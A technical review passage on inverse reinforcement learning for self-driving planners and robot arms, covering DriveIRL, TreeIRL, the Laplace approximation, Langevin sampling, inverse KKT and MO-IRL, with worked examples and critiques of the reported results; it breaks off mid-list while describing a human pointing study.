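Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the softmax to train DriveIRL, a planner for Motional's self-driving cars. In each planning cycle, DriveIRL generates candidate paths, discards the unsafe ones and scores the rest. A controller then follows the path with the best score.

The generator takes the car's current state, the map and the route. It applies a range of constant accelerations along the lane, from hard braking at −5.0 m/s² to a moderate 1.5 m/s². If the car is off the centre of the lane, short curves with preset turning radii lead it back. The generator usually produces 50 to 150 candidates. They all follow the route and stay within the vehicle's limits, so the scorer does not have to learn to keep the car on the road.

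The safety filter checks whether the car could still stop in time if it followed a candidate path for one second and then braked firmly. The car's braking builds up gradually to 2.5 m/s², while the filter assumes that all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s² immediately. A candidate passes if the gap to the vehicle ahead never falls below 1.5 metres. If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, the one in front stops in 14.3 metres, and a candidate that holds its speed for the first second needs about 33.5 metres. It therefore passes only if the initial gap is at least about 21 metres. The filter thus imposes a minimum following distance, whatever the scorer has learned. It cannot guarantee that the car will stop in time if the vehicle ahead brakes harder than assumed.

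The scorer is a small neural network with about 88,700 parameters. Its inputs are six groups of features that engineers designed:

- the time to a predicted collision;
- the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead;
- the maximum jerk, which is the rate of change of acceleration;
- the maximum sideways acceleration;
- how smoothly the candidate continues the past second of driving;
- speed relative to the limit.

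The network turns each group into a score, taking the other groups into account, and adds the scores up with learned weights.

### Learning from 556 hours of driving

The demonstrations were 182,032 recordings of skilled human driving in central Las Vegas, each 11 seconds long, or about 556 hours in total. Three fifths went to training. Phan-Minh and colleagues mainly wanted the car to follow traffic well, so they left out lane changes.

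A recorded human trajectory almost never matches a candidate path exactly. The method therefore uses the closest safe candidate as $\tau^*$, much as Byravan and colleagues projected arm demonstrations onto a graph. Using the recording itself cut the comfort score from 0.84 to 0.55 in simulation, probably because the network can learn to recognise a human recording by details that no candidate has. Skipping the safety check before choosing the closest candidate raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 3.6%.

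They also changed the loss to $-(1-P(\tau^*))^2 \log P(\tau^*)$, known as focal loss, which puts more weight on demonstrations to which the model assigns low probability. This loss scales each demonstration's ordinary gradient by a factor that is about 40 times as large at probability 0.1 as at 0.9. The change helped with rare manoeuvres such as turns. However, training no longer matches average features, even for a linear reward, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not apply.

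In the main simulated test, the planner drove 3,000 held-out scenes of ten seconds each, while the other vehicles replayed their recorded motions. One baseline was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula that sets acceleration from the speed and the gap ahead. The other baseline followed the lane at constant speed.

| Planner | Collision rate (%) | Tailgating rate (%) | Distance from the human trajectory | Comfort score |
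|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.20 | 0.815 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.35 | 0.830 |
| IDM | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.48 | 0.898 |
| Constant speed | 16.1 | 16.6 | 3.96 | 0.992 |

The distance is in metres, with a penalty for differences in heading. DriveIRL stayed about half as far from the human as IDM did, and the filter hardly affected this, so this advantage comes from the scorer and the proposals. The filter reduced tailgating by about two thirds. It also reduced collisions, but only from about nine to three in 3,000 scenes.

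Even without the filter, the scorer avoided most collisions, but it relied on an engineered feature, the time to collision. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed that input, the collision rate rose to 5.5%. They did not compare the scorer with a random or hand-tuned choice among the same candidates, which would have shown how much the learned reward adds to the proposals.

### Fifteen miles on the Strip

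The road test took place on the Las Vegas Strip, in heavy traffic with abrupt cut-ins and busy pick-up zones outside hotels. A trained operator sat at the wheel and was required to take over in situations such as construction zones and bus stops. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and the operator also took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only when required.

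These distances are too short to show that the filter helped. At a rate of two unplanned takeovers per 8.8 miles, there is about a 20% chance of seeing none in 6.9 miles. The test shows that the whole system can follow real traffic for miles at a time. It can't measure collisions, because the operator intervenes first. It also can't be used to evaluate the learned reward, because no other planner drove the route for comparison.

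### The same scorer with better proposals

Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), also at Motional, supplied much of the missing comparison in *TreeIRL*. They kept DriveIRL's type of scorer, trained it on 1,360 hours of human driving, and replaced the generator of candidate paths. They had found that most of DriveIRL's candidates brake or accelerate too much for the scene. Sometimes none is suitable, so no scorer could choose a good one.

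The new generator is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and explores the branches that have gone well more often. It picks one of five levels of jerk for each half second of an eight-second horizon, which gives $5^{16}$, or about 150 billion, possible sequences. The search runs 400 iterations in roughly 10 milliseconds, guided by a hand-written reward for speed, comfort and clearance. Such a search normally returns one action, but TreeIRL takes 100 trajectories from the most visited branches and uses the learned scorer to select one.

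In 134 simulated scenes where another car cut in sharply, TreeIRL collided in 19%, compared with 31% when the car followed the search's top trajectory without using the learned reward. DriveIRL with its filter collided in 16%, but its driving was less comfortable. Across all 7,051 simulated scenes, the learned reward made little difference to collisions or to the distance from the human trajectory.

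Tomov and colleagues then drove all four planners on public roads in Las Vegas. The takeovers in this table are those for unsafe driving, with counts calculated from the reported rates:

| Planner | Autonomous miles | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover | Miles per report of discomfort | Miles per brake tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 45 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 87.9 | 13 | 6.8 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
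| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 15 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 1.08 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 15 | 17.9 | 2.4 | 1.11 |

Adding the filter to DriveIRL made takeovers nearly five times rarer, and adding the learned scorer to tree search made them 2.3 times rarer. If tree search alone and TreeIRL had the same takeover rate, and takeovers were independent, a gap at least this large in TreeIRL's favour would arise about 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that a reward learned from human driving improved a car's behaviour on the road.

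It is less certain what TreeIRL improved. Safety drivers take over when the car's behaviour feels dangerous, but when Tomov and colleagues replayed the takeovers in simulation, a substantial number would not have led to a collision. The people on board reported jerky driving every 13.4 miles with TreeIRL, compared with every 2.8 miles with tree search alone. Yet the car's logs recorded brake taps almost equally often with both. The scorer may have reduced a kind of roughness that doesn't show up in brake taps, or expectations may have influenced the reports.

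We can learn less about the reward from comparing TreeIRL with DriveIRL, because the generator, the rule for picking the closest candidate in training and the software that smooths the chosen trajectory all changed. Tomov and colleagues describe the gain in safety as close to two orders of magnitude. That figure fits the results for failures to keep a safe distance behind another car, of which TreeIRL had none. Across all safety takeovers, the gain is about 12-fold.

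TreeIRL controls only speed along a given lane, and its learned score is not a complete reward. The scorer learns only what to add to the hand-written reward, because that reward determines where the candidates cluster. Tomov and colleagues suggest putting a learned reward inside the search but did not try it.

### Scorers as teachers and as objectives

Candidate scoring has become a common design for self-driving cars. Aurora, another self-driving company, describes a "Proposer-Ranker" architecture for its vehicles in *AI Alignment*. According to *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), early scorers learned from each candidate's distance to the human trajectory, and later ones added rule-based measures of good driving. The planner in that paper uses no human demonstrations.

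Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, still learned from people, but they used the scorer as a teacher. They had 11,162 recordings of people taking over from the driving software in cars in Chinese cities. Copying these corrections can teach the car to react late, since drivers often intervene only once something has gone wrong. So they built candidates from the software's plans, randomly altered versions of those plans, and the human correction shifted to start earlier.

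They trained the scorer with a softmax loss that raises the probability of the candidate closest to the recorded driving. For moments shortly before a takeover, they gave this loss a tenth of its usual weight and added a second loss that lowers the score of the recorded trajectory relative to the alternatives. The second loss averages over the alternatives, so duplicating the whole set would not change it. The softmax loss can change if some candidates are copied more than others.

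The scorer then chose better training targets for the driving software, which runs in the car without the scorer. In simulations reconstructed from real drives, the software's success rate rose from 70.9% to 81.6%, compared with 75.3% for copying the recorded driving directly. The gain over direct copying comes from the new candidates and the scorer together.

*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats a trained scorer as a reward function and, during driving, searches for the trajectory with the highest score instead of choosing from a fixed set. Poor proposals therefore no longer limit the car, but the search can reach trajectories unlike any in the scorer's training data, where a high score may be an error.

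## A simulated arm that learns from the neighbourhood of each demonstration

A short list of candidate paths covers most of what a car might sensibly do on a city street, but there is no such list for the torques of a robot arm. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) uses no alternative trajectories. The method calculates how the total reward would change if the demonstrated actions changed slightly, and uses that slope and curvature to estimate the integral over all trajectories. Learning never calls a planner, so planner errors can't distort the weights. But the method ignores the reward far from the demonstrations.

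### Replacing the integral with a Gaussian

Put all the actions of one demonstration into a single vector $u$ with $d$ entries (700 for seven torques at 100 time steps). With deterministic dynamics and a known starting state, the total reward is a function $r(u)$ of the actions alone. The maximum entropy model gives the demonstration the probability density

$$P(u) = \frac{e^{r(u)}}{\int e^{r(\tilde u)}\, d\tilde u}.$$

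Let $g$ be the gradient of $r$ at the demonstration, which is its slope in each of the $d$ directions, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. If the actions change by $\delta$, the reward is approximately

$$r(u+\delta) \approx r(u) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta.$$

This is accurate for small changes. The Laplace approximation uses it for all changes, however large, because the integral then has a formula. Completing the square gives

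$$g^\top \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta = \tfrac12 (\delta + H^{-1}g)^\top H (\delta + H^{-1}g) - \tfrac12\, g^\top H^{-1} g.$$

Suppose the reward curves downwards in every direction, so that $H$ is negative definite. The first term on the right is then the exponent of a Gaussian, which integrates to $(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|-H|^{-1/2}$. The factor $e^{r(u)}$ appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves

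$$\log P(u) \approx \tfrac12\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac12 \log|-H| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

(The published version of this last formula has $|H|$ in place of $|-H|$, although the line before it has the minus sign. Without it, the determinant is negative whenever $d$ is odd.)

The quadratic peaks at $\delta = -H^{-1}g$, where the reward is higher than at the demonstration by $-\tfrac12 g^\top H^{-1} g$. The first term of the log likelihood is therefore minus the reward the demonstrator lost by not reaching the peak. It is zero if the gradient is zero. Methods based on optimality conditions, which researchers have used to explain human reaching, rely only on the gradient being zero. The second term increases with curvature, because a sharper peak concentrates more of the probability nearby. The likelihood is highest for a reward that puts the demonstration near the top of a sharp peak.

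The two terms have opposing effects when all the weights grow together. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, doubling the weights doubles the shortfall from the peak, but it also makes the peak sharper and adds $\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2$ to the second term. At the best overall scale, the demonstrations fall short of the peak by $d/2$ on average, or half a unit of reward per entry of $u$.

### One action by hand

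Take a single action with reward $r(u) = -w(u-1)^2$, so that the best action is 1 and $w$ says how much deviations matter. The demonstrator chose $u = 1.2$. The gradient there is $-2w \times 0.2 = -0.4w$ and the second derivative is $-2w$, so the log likelihood is

$$-0.04w + \tfrac12\log(2w) - \tfrac12\log 2\pi.$$

Its slope is $-0.04 + 1/(2w)$, which is zero at $w = 12.5$. The shortfall is then $12.5 \times 0.04 = 0.5$, as the rule for the overall scale requires, and the model's standard deviation is 0.2, the same as the demonstrator's error. The log likelihood is 0.19 at this weight and about −0.6 at $w = 1$ and $w = 50$. A second demonstration at 0.9 would raise the best weight to 20, because the average squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025. If the demonstrator had chosen exactly 1, the weight would have grown without limit, as it did for the commuter who always took the shortest route.

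The answer is exact here because the reward is quadratic and the action can take any value. When the action has limits, the formula can return too low a weight. Suppose the best setting of a pedal would be 2, but the pedal stops at 1 and the driver holds it there. The driver could not do better, but the Gaussian includes settings that the pedal can't reach. The formula therefore counts the gap of 1 as an error and gives a weight of only 0.5, as if the driver had been careless.

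### A second peak

Now give the reward another peak of the same shape at $u = -1$, and let $b$ be the difference in height:

$$r(u) = \max\left\{-12.5(u-1)^2,\; b - 12.5(u+1)^2\right\}.$$

For a demonstration at 1.2, the gradient, the second derivative and the approximate likelihood are the same as before for any $b$, as long as the second peak isn't so high that the first is no longer a separate peak. The true partition function is larger by a factor of about $1 + e^b$, so the approximation overstates the probability of the demonstration by a factor of 2 when the peaks are equal and 21 when $b = 3$.

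If seven demonstrators in ten chose the peak at 1 and three the peak at −1, an exact learner would estimate $b = \log(3/7) = -0.85$. The Laplace learner treats these as ten equally good demonstrations on two equally sharp peaks, so every value of $b$ fits them equally well. If it returns a positive $b$, a planner that searches the whole range will send the robot to the less popular peak.

Levine and Koltun argue that considering only the neighbourhood of each demonstration can also be an advantage. In their example, a skilled driver takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. An exact maximum entropy learner has to account for the route as well as the turns, so it lowers the reward of the better roads that the driver did not take. The Laplace learner assumes only that each demonstration is locally optimal, which is a weaker assumption than global optimality and probably more realistic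 for complicated tasks.

In practice, the features usually link the height of a peak to its shape. A Gaussian bump of height $h$ and width $s$ has curvature $-h/s^2$ at its top, so if an engineer fixes the width, the steepness near a demonstration determines the height. Without such a link, the data don't determine how a region that no demonstrator visited compares with one that a demonstrator did visit.

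### Long trajectories and valleys

Computing $H^{-1}g$ directly takes time proportional to the cube of $d$, so a trajectory twice as long takes eight times as long to evaluate. Levine and Koltun reduce this to twice as long by using the order of events in time. The reward at each step depends only on the state and action at that step, and an action affects only later states. Write $A_t$ for the derivative of state $x_t$ with respect to $x_{t-1}$, and $B_t$ for its derivative with respect to the action $u_t$. The gradient then comes from one pass backwards along the trajectory,

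$$\lambda_t = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_t} + A_{t+1}^\top \lambda_{t+1}, \qquad g_t = \frac{\partial r}{\partial u_t} + B_t^\top \lambda_t,$$

where the partial derivatives refer to the reward at step $t$ and $\lambda$ is zero beyond the last step. Here $\lambda_t$ collects the effect of a change in $x_t$ on all the reward still to come.

The Hessian has a similar structure except for one term, which contains the second derivatives of the dynamics. It can link every action to every other. Levine and Koltun drop it, which amounts to treating the dynamics as linear near the demonstration. Two more passes, one in each direction, then give $H^{-1}g$ and the determinant in time proportional to the length of the trajectory. Each demonstration has in effect become a linear system with a quadratic cost, the exception for which the continuous backward pass has a formula, and a second version of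 the algorithm starts from that formula. Both versions gave results similar to those of the full calculation. (Anyone implementing the method should use the project page, where Levine and Koltun correct an indexing error in the published matrix of derivatives.)

A standard optimiser can now adjust the weights, but it needs a starting point where the likelihood is defined. Under arbitrary initial weights, a demonstration may well lie in a valley of the reward, where the approximate integral is infinite and the logarithm of the determinant may be undefined. The method therefore adds a dummy feature with zero gradient and a Hessian of minus the identity matrix, which acts like a reward for staying close to each demonstrated action. Its weight $\theta_r$ starts small and doubles until every demonstration lies on a peak. For example, if the largest upward curvature is 5, weights of 1, 2 and 4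 are too small and 8 is enough.

This reward must be removed before learning ends, because with it any recording could be explained as an attempt to reproduce that recording. But removing it too fast makes the Hessian nearly singular, so Levine and Koltun solve a sequence of problems, each with the extra term $-\tfrac12\mu\theta_r^2 + \lambda\theta_r$ (this $\lambda$ is a scalar unrelated to the $\lambda_t$ above). After each problem they lower $\lambda$ by $\mu\theta_r$, and if $\theta_r$ has not decreased, they also multiply $\mu$ by ten. This augmented Lagrangian method gradually brings $\theta_r$ to zero while the other weights adjust.

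The reward can be a weighted sum of features or a Gaussian process, which is a smooth function of the features that interpolates between learned values at chosen points. Levine and Koltun put these points on the demonstrated trajectories.

### Points, arms and cars in simulation

The first two tasks have the same reward, which consists of a Gaussian peak in the centre of a plane, four pits around it, and a penalty on the square of each action. In the navigation task, a point moves across the plane in continuous steps. In the arm task, the demonstrator sets the torques of a flat arm with $n$ links, and the reward depends on where the end of the arm is. Each link has an angle and a velocity, so the state has $2n$ dimensions.

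To test the learned reward, Levine and Koltun start from 32 new states and compute the best path under the learned reward and the best path under the true one, then compare how much true reward each collects. They first solve a discretised version of the task and then refine the result, so that both paths are globally optimal. This is a more demanding test than predicting held-out demonstrations, although the scene and dynamics are the same as in learning.

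For navigation, they produced globally optimal demonstrations by solving the discretised task, and locally optimal ones by optimising the actions from a random start. They repeated each test eight times with a growing number of demonstrations. Both versions of their method converged to the correct behaviour with either kind of demonstration. The grid-based maximum entropy method did not converge to it with locally optimal demonstrations, however many it received, and it also suffered from discretisation error.

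The features made the reward easier to learn. Each method had a grid of 25 Gaussian bumps, which can reproduce the true reward well and tie height to steepness. In a test on a two-link arm, Levine and Koltun replaced the grid with just the coordinates of the arm's end. The true reward is not a weighted sum of these coordinates, and only the Gaussian process version could still learn it.

As the number of links grew, the processing time of both versions rose moderately and the quality of the reward hardly changed. The grid-based method was intractable beyond two links. A third method learns a value function directly but divides the actions into cells, and its processing time grew exponentially with the number of links. The arm's only obstacles were smooth pits, so the test shows that the method can handle many dimensions, but not whether it can handle clutter.

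The last task used human demonstrations. People drove a simulated car with continuous steering, accelerator and brakes, in three styles: an aggressive driver who cut in front of others, an evasive driver who was fast but kept clear of them, and a tailgater. The Gaussian process version learned from sixteen 13-second examples. Its features were speed, distance from the lane centre, and Gaussians covering the front, back and sides of the other cars. Nobody knows the true reward here, so Levine and Koltun compared the paths it produced with held-out human driving from the same starting states:

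| Style | Driver | Average speed (kph) | Seconds close behind a car | Seconds close in front of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned reward | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned reward | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned reward | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

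Levine and Koltun call the two sets of figures similar, which is true for the aggressive driver but less so for the tailgater. The learned tailgating reward produces a car that is 15% slower than the human, spends more time behind other cars and is never close in front of one. This is probably because the human sometimes overtook one car and found another to follow, whereas the learned reward favours staying behind the first. A local method would make this kind of mistake, since leaving one car for another means crossing a stretch of low reward between two peaks. A single table isn't enough evidence to establish this, and there was no other method to compare with.

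All of these experiments ran in simulation, where the learner had the exact dynamics of the arm or car and the demonstrator's exact actions. With a real arm, friction and delays make the model inaccurate, and guiding the arm by hand records its positions but not the torques the motors would have needed.

### Where the method does not apply

The features must be differentiable with respect to states and actions. Numerical derivatives are good enough, but features that jump between values are a problem. Byravan and colleagues use a yes-or-no feature for whether the hand is above a laptop, and its derivative is zero everywhere except at the laptop's edge. If a demonstration keeps well clear of the laptop, the feature's weight has no effect on $g$ or $H$, so the method can't learn from that demonstration to avoid laptops.

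The derivation also assumes deterministic dynamics and a fixed number of time steps. The method treats every demonstration as only locally optimal, so when a demonstrator chose the best route overall, it doesn't use that information. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that older methods can learn more from each example in such cases.

Byravan and colleagues point out that the demonstration shows where to expand the reward only during learning. A new scene has no demonstration, and an arm moving around obstacles has many separate families of good motions. Starting from the wrong family can produce a motion that fits the learned reward locally but that people would still reject, so they searched a graph first.

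The formula also assumes that the demonstrator acts alone. Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020) report in *Diversity in Action* that researchers had used it on data from interacting cars by treating the other drivers as obstacles on fixed paths. Muench and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of two walkers who react to each other. The rewards were quadratic and the dynamics linear, so the expansion itself caused no error. One walker's true weights were 0.40 on distance to the goal, 1.50 on effort and 2.50 on mirroring the other's steps. The single-person method returned about 0.25, 1.03 and 1.95, which are between 62% and 78% of the true values. Scaling all the weights by the same factor would not change the best path, but these ratios differ, so the balance between the weights is also wrong. An extended version that models both walkers recovered the true weights.

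Muench and colleagues tested their extended method, which uses the same expansion, on a simulated car with a non-quadratic reward. It predicted less variation in the car's motion than value iteration on a fine grid did. This error distorts a learner's estimate of how consistent the demonstrators are.

### Checks on recorded traffic

Later researchers compared the Laplace approximation with its rivals on recordings of real drivers. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* reports one such comparison on roundabouts. It gave the same features to three learners that differ in how they estimate the partition function, then measured the average distance between the predicted and the actual path:

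| Estimate of the partition function | Error when driving freely (m) | Error when merging (m) | Merging error on new roads (m) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 60 to 90 |
| Best trajectory only | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1,260 to 1,800 |
| Sum over sampled candidates | 0.21 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 5 to 6 |

The Laplace approximation performed about as well as using the best trajectory alone, or better, and trained 14 to 30 times faster because it doesn't solve the forward problem. In free driving, its paths were nearly as accurate as the sampling method's, but all 33 test drives in that setting were most likely under the sampling method. This is consistent with a reward that gives the right best path but the wrong spread of human driving around it. However, the likelihood test used the sampling method's own candidates, which gave that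 method an advantage. The study also found that noisy data or badly chosen features could make the Hessian calculation unstable.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, reject the approximation because they doubt its accuracy for complicated costs. They keep the maximum entropy model, with a cost $C(u)$ in place of $-r(u)$, and estimate the expected features from samples. Each sample starts as a simple guess at the controls and changes step by step according to

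$$u_{s+1} = u_s - \frac{\delta^2}{2}\, C'(u_s) + \delta z_s,$$

where $\delta$ is now a step size and $z_s$ is fresh random noise from a standard Gaussian. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, moves the controls downhill in cost and shakes them at the same time. With small steps and enough of them, the samples follow the distribution $e^{-C(u)}/Z$. For the one-action example with $w = 12.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a step from 1.2 moves the action to 1.175 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the long run the samples spread around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.21, close to the exact 0.2.

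The sampler doesn't use a quadratic formula, so the cost can have any smooth shape, including one defined by a neural network that scores the whole trajectory at once. But like Kretzschmar and colleagues' sampler for pedestrians, this sampler has trouble moving between peaks. In the two-peaked example, the midpoint between the equal peaks is about 270,000 times less likely than either top. A sampler that starts on one peak will almost never reach the other in the 64 steps that Xu and colleagues use, so in such a case it would be nearly as local as the method it replaces.

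They tested it on two sets of highway recordings. One came from an autonomous vehicle in Massachusetts, and the other from dense traffic on the US-101. The US-101 data do not include the drivers' control inputs, so Xu and colleagues inferred them from the recorded motion of each vehicle. The paths that these inferred controls produce differ from the recorded positions by 0.97 metres (root mean square). All the costs in this table are weighted sums of the same ten features:

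| Method | Massachusetts, error after 3 s (m) | US-101, error after 4 s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.02 | 4.92 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.99 | 4.53 |
| Best trajectory from a standard optimiser | 0.79 | 1.87 |
| Gradient descent, without noise | 0.66 | 2.14 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.64 | 1.86 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the Laplace method's poor result to the inaccuracy of the approximation, but their figures suggest that the result is at least partly due to the method never generating trajectories under the current cost during learning. Langevin sampling and the two variants without noise all generate such trajectories and correct the cost when they go wrong. The two variants don't try to represent the spread of the distribution, yet gradient descent achieves roughly 90% of Langevin sampling's improvement over the Laplace method on both sets of recordings. The standard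 optimiser achieves nearly all of that improvement on the US-101, though only 57% in Massachusetts.

The Laplace method barely beats the assumption that cars keep a constant velocity, which is also odd given how well it did on the roundabouts. Several of the ten features are distances, such as the distance to the lane centre. A plain distance has a kink at zero and no curvature on either side, so if these features were not squared, the Hessian would contain little information about them. Xu and colleagues did not compare the approximate partition function with an accurate one, which would have separated the error of the approximation from the effect of unsuitable features.

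In the highway study, sampling took about three times as much computation as the Laplace method, at three minutes per pass through the Massachusetts data instead of one. Training a second network to propose good starting points shortened the sampling, and 8 Langevin steps were then as accurate as 32 without it. Sampling from a learned policy takes this idea further, and researchers have used it to train a real PR2 arm. The highway study measured only how well the learned cost functions predict recorded traffic when the other cars' movements are given in advance. It did not use them to drive a vehicle.

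## Human reaching motions explained with an optimal control solver

The Laplace approximation favours weights that make the gradient at the demonstration small and the peak around it sharp. Another family of methods keeps only the requirement of a small gradient and doesn't use probabilities. These methods assume that the demonstration solves an optimisation problem, and they choose the weights for which it comes closest to satisfying the conditions any solution must meet. They need no planner during learning, and they can treat contact with a door handle or a table as a constraint on the motion instead of a preference.

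### A residual in place of a probability

Suppose a trajectory $x$ costs $w \cdot \phi(x)$ and has to satisfy constraints $g_j(x) \le 0$, such as staying on the near side of a wall. If $x$ is the best permitted motion, then under mild conditions there are numbers $\lambda_j \ge 0$ for which

$$\sum_i w_i \nabla \phi_i(x) + \sum_j \lambda_j \nabla g_j(x) = 0, \qquad \lambda_j\, g_j(x) = 0.$$

These are part of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. The multiplier $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly constraint $j$ keeps the cost from decreasing further, and the second equation makes it zero unless the motion is at that constraint's limit. Lasting contacts are equality constraints, whose multipliers can have either sign.

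A planner solves for $x$ given $w$. *Inverse KKT* (Englert, Vien and Toussaint, 2017) instead substitutes the demonstration for $x$ and solves for $w$. The left side of the first equation is then a residual, and the method minimises its squared length, summed over the demonstrations. For any given weights, the best multipliers have a formula, and substituting it leaves a loss of the form $w^\top \Lambda w$, where the matrix $\Lambda$ depends only on the demonstrations, the features and the constraints. Setting every weight to zero would make this loss zero, so the weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1. The result is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

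Suppose a person slides a hand along a rail towards a target at 10 centimetres and stops at 8. The cost is $w_1(x-10)^2 + w_2 x^2$, where the first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises effort. The residual is $2w_1(8-10) + 2w_2 \cdot 8 = -4w_1 + 16w_2$. Weights of 0.5 each give a residual of 6 and a loss of 36, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make both zero.

With a wall at 8, the residual becomes $-4w_1 + 16w_2 + \lambda$, and with $\lambda \ge 0$ any $w_1$ between 0.8 and 1 can make it zero. A hand pressed against the wall shows only that the person wanted to go at least that far. Englert and colleagues' formula for the multipliers doesn't check their sign, so here it would accept any weights. A learner that overlooks the wall still returns 0.8 and 0.2, even if the person's true weights are 0.95 and 0.05 and the hand would have gone to 9.5 without the wall. Its residual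 is also zero, so the residual doesn't reveal the error.

### Sliding a box

Englert and colleagues compared their method with Levine and Koltun's on a task in which a point had to touch a line on its way to a goal. Levine and Koltun's method has no constraints, so Englert and colleagues added the contact to its cost as another term. After training on four scenes, the two methods had similar errors on eight new ones. But the point missed the line by about 0.001 units when contact was a cost term, and only by rounding error when it was a constraint.

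In a harder task, a two-fingered hand had to slide a box across a table to a given position. The method learned 537 parameters from three synthetic demonstrations in 49 seconds. A black-box search, which planned a new motion for every set of weights it tried, took nearly two hours and ended with 26 times the squared error. Englert and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot. In one task, opening a door, the learned cost function generalised to other door angles.

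The method is very sensitive to noise. In a test with a seven-jointed arm reaching for a target, Englert and colleagues added random errors to optimal demonstrations and counted a run as successful if the arm came within a centimetre of the target. The method failed when the standard deviation of the errors exceeded 0.00002, which is about a thousandth of a degree if the unit is radians.

Much of this happens because differentiating the recorded angles amplifies their noise. At 100 samples a second, a random error of 0.1 degrees in each angle produces an error of about 2,400 degrees per second squared in the acceleration, whereas the acceleration of a smooth 100-degree swing lasting 1.2 seconds peaks at about 400. Computing the gradient of a squared acceleration takes differences again, which amplifies the noise further. Because the learner minimizes the residual, it moves weight away from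 features that amplify noise, whether or not the demonstrator cared about them.

### Comparison trajectories from a solver

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) returns to the maximum entropy model, which needs no gradient at the demonstration. Its method, MO-IRL, replaces the partition function with a sum over the demonstration and a very small set of other trajectories. An optimal control solver, a trajectory optimiser that also returns the controls, produces these other trajectories using the weights from earlier rounds.

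Let $\Phi^*$ be the feature totals of the demonstration and $\Phi_i$ those of comparison trajectory $i$. Given the current weights $w$, the method looks for the change $\Delta w$ that minimises

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_i \gamma_i\, e^{-\Delta w \cdot (\Phi_i - \Phi^*)}\Big), \qquad \gamma_i = e^{-w \cdot (\Phi_i - \Phi^*)}.$$

The factor $\gamma_i$ weights each comparison. A trajectory whose cost is 2 lower than the demonstration's gets a factor of 7.4, and one whose cost is 8 higher gets 0.0003. The learner can therefore discard old trajectories, and in the experiments it kept only the latest. With a single comparison, the loss falls fastest in the direction $\Phi_1 - \Phi^*$, the planned features minus the demonstrated ones. The maximum margin update has the same direction, so MO-IRL again uses one planned path, whereas the exact gradient is computed from a distribution over paths.

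The method differs from others in its step-size rule. The learner first tries the full step, solves the control problem with the new weights, and compares the resulting trajectory with the demonstration. It accepts the step if the gap between their costs has shrunk sufficiently or their features have moved closer together. Otherwise it divides the step by four and solves again, and it stops learning after ten failures. Each accepted step therefore has to improve the motion that the solver produces. However, the overall size of the weights no longer measures how consistent the demonstrator was.

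Mehrdad and colleagues compared MO-IRL with two older sampling methods. PI²-IRL uses 20 noisy copies of the demonstration throughout. IS-IRL starts from the same kind of copies, adds solver trajectories as it goes, and keeps them all. In the main test, a simulated seven-jointed Kuka arm had to reach a target among four boxes, with 37 features and one demonstration. The costs in this table come from the true cost function, in units of 10,000:

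| Method | Trajectories used | Learning time (s) | Cost, same scene | Cost, boxes and target moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-IRL | 14 | 22 | 8.6 | 365 |
| IS-IRL | 55 | 51 | 8.9 | 394 |
| PI²-IRL | 20 | 100 | 323 (missed target) | 380 (missed target) |
| True weights | – | – | 7.6 | 183 |

In the original scene, MO-IRL came within 14% of the best possible cost and was more than twice as fast as IS-IRL. The last column is harder to interpret because a low score there doesn't mean a good motion. After the boxes had moved, the motion planned with the true weights hit them, while MO-IRL's motion avoided them. PI²-IRL scored better than IS-IRL without reaching the target.

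In tests where a point moved around obstacles on three maps, MO-IRL needed two to six rounds and ended 1%, 19% and 13% above the optimal cost. IS-IRL did about as well on two maps but failed to reach the target on the third. All the demonstrations came from the same solver and features that the learner used, and the tests did not use a real robot.

### Fifteen people pointing at a bar

Human movement is a harder test, since nobody knows the true cost or even the right features. Two later studies applied MO-IRL to recordings that Berret and colleagues had published in 2011. Seated volunteers pointed at a vertical bar in front of them, moving only the shoulder and elbow, from five starting postures with 20 trials each. The studies model the arm as two rigid links in a plane and offer the learner seven candidate costs:

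- hand velocity;
- joint velocity;
- joint acceleration;
- joint torque;
- the rate of change of torque;
- mechanical energy;
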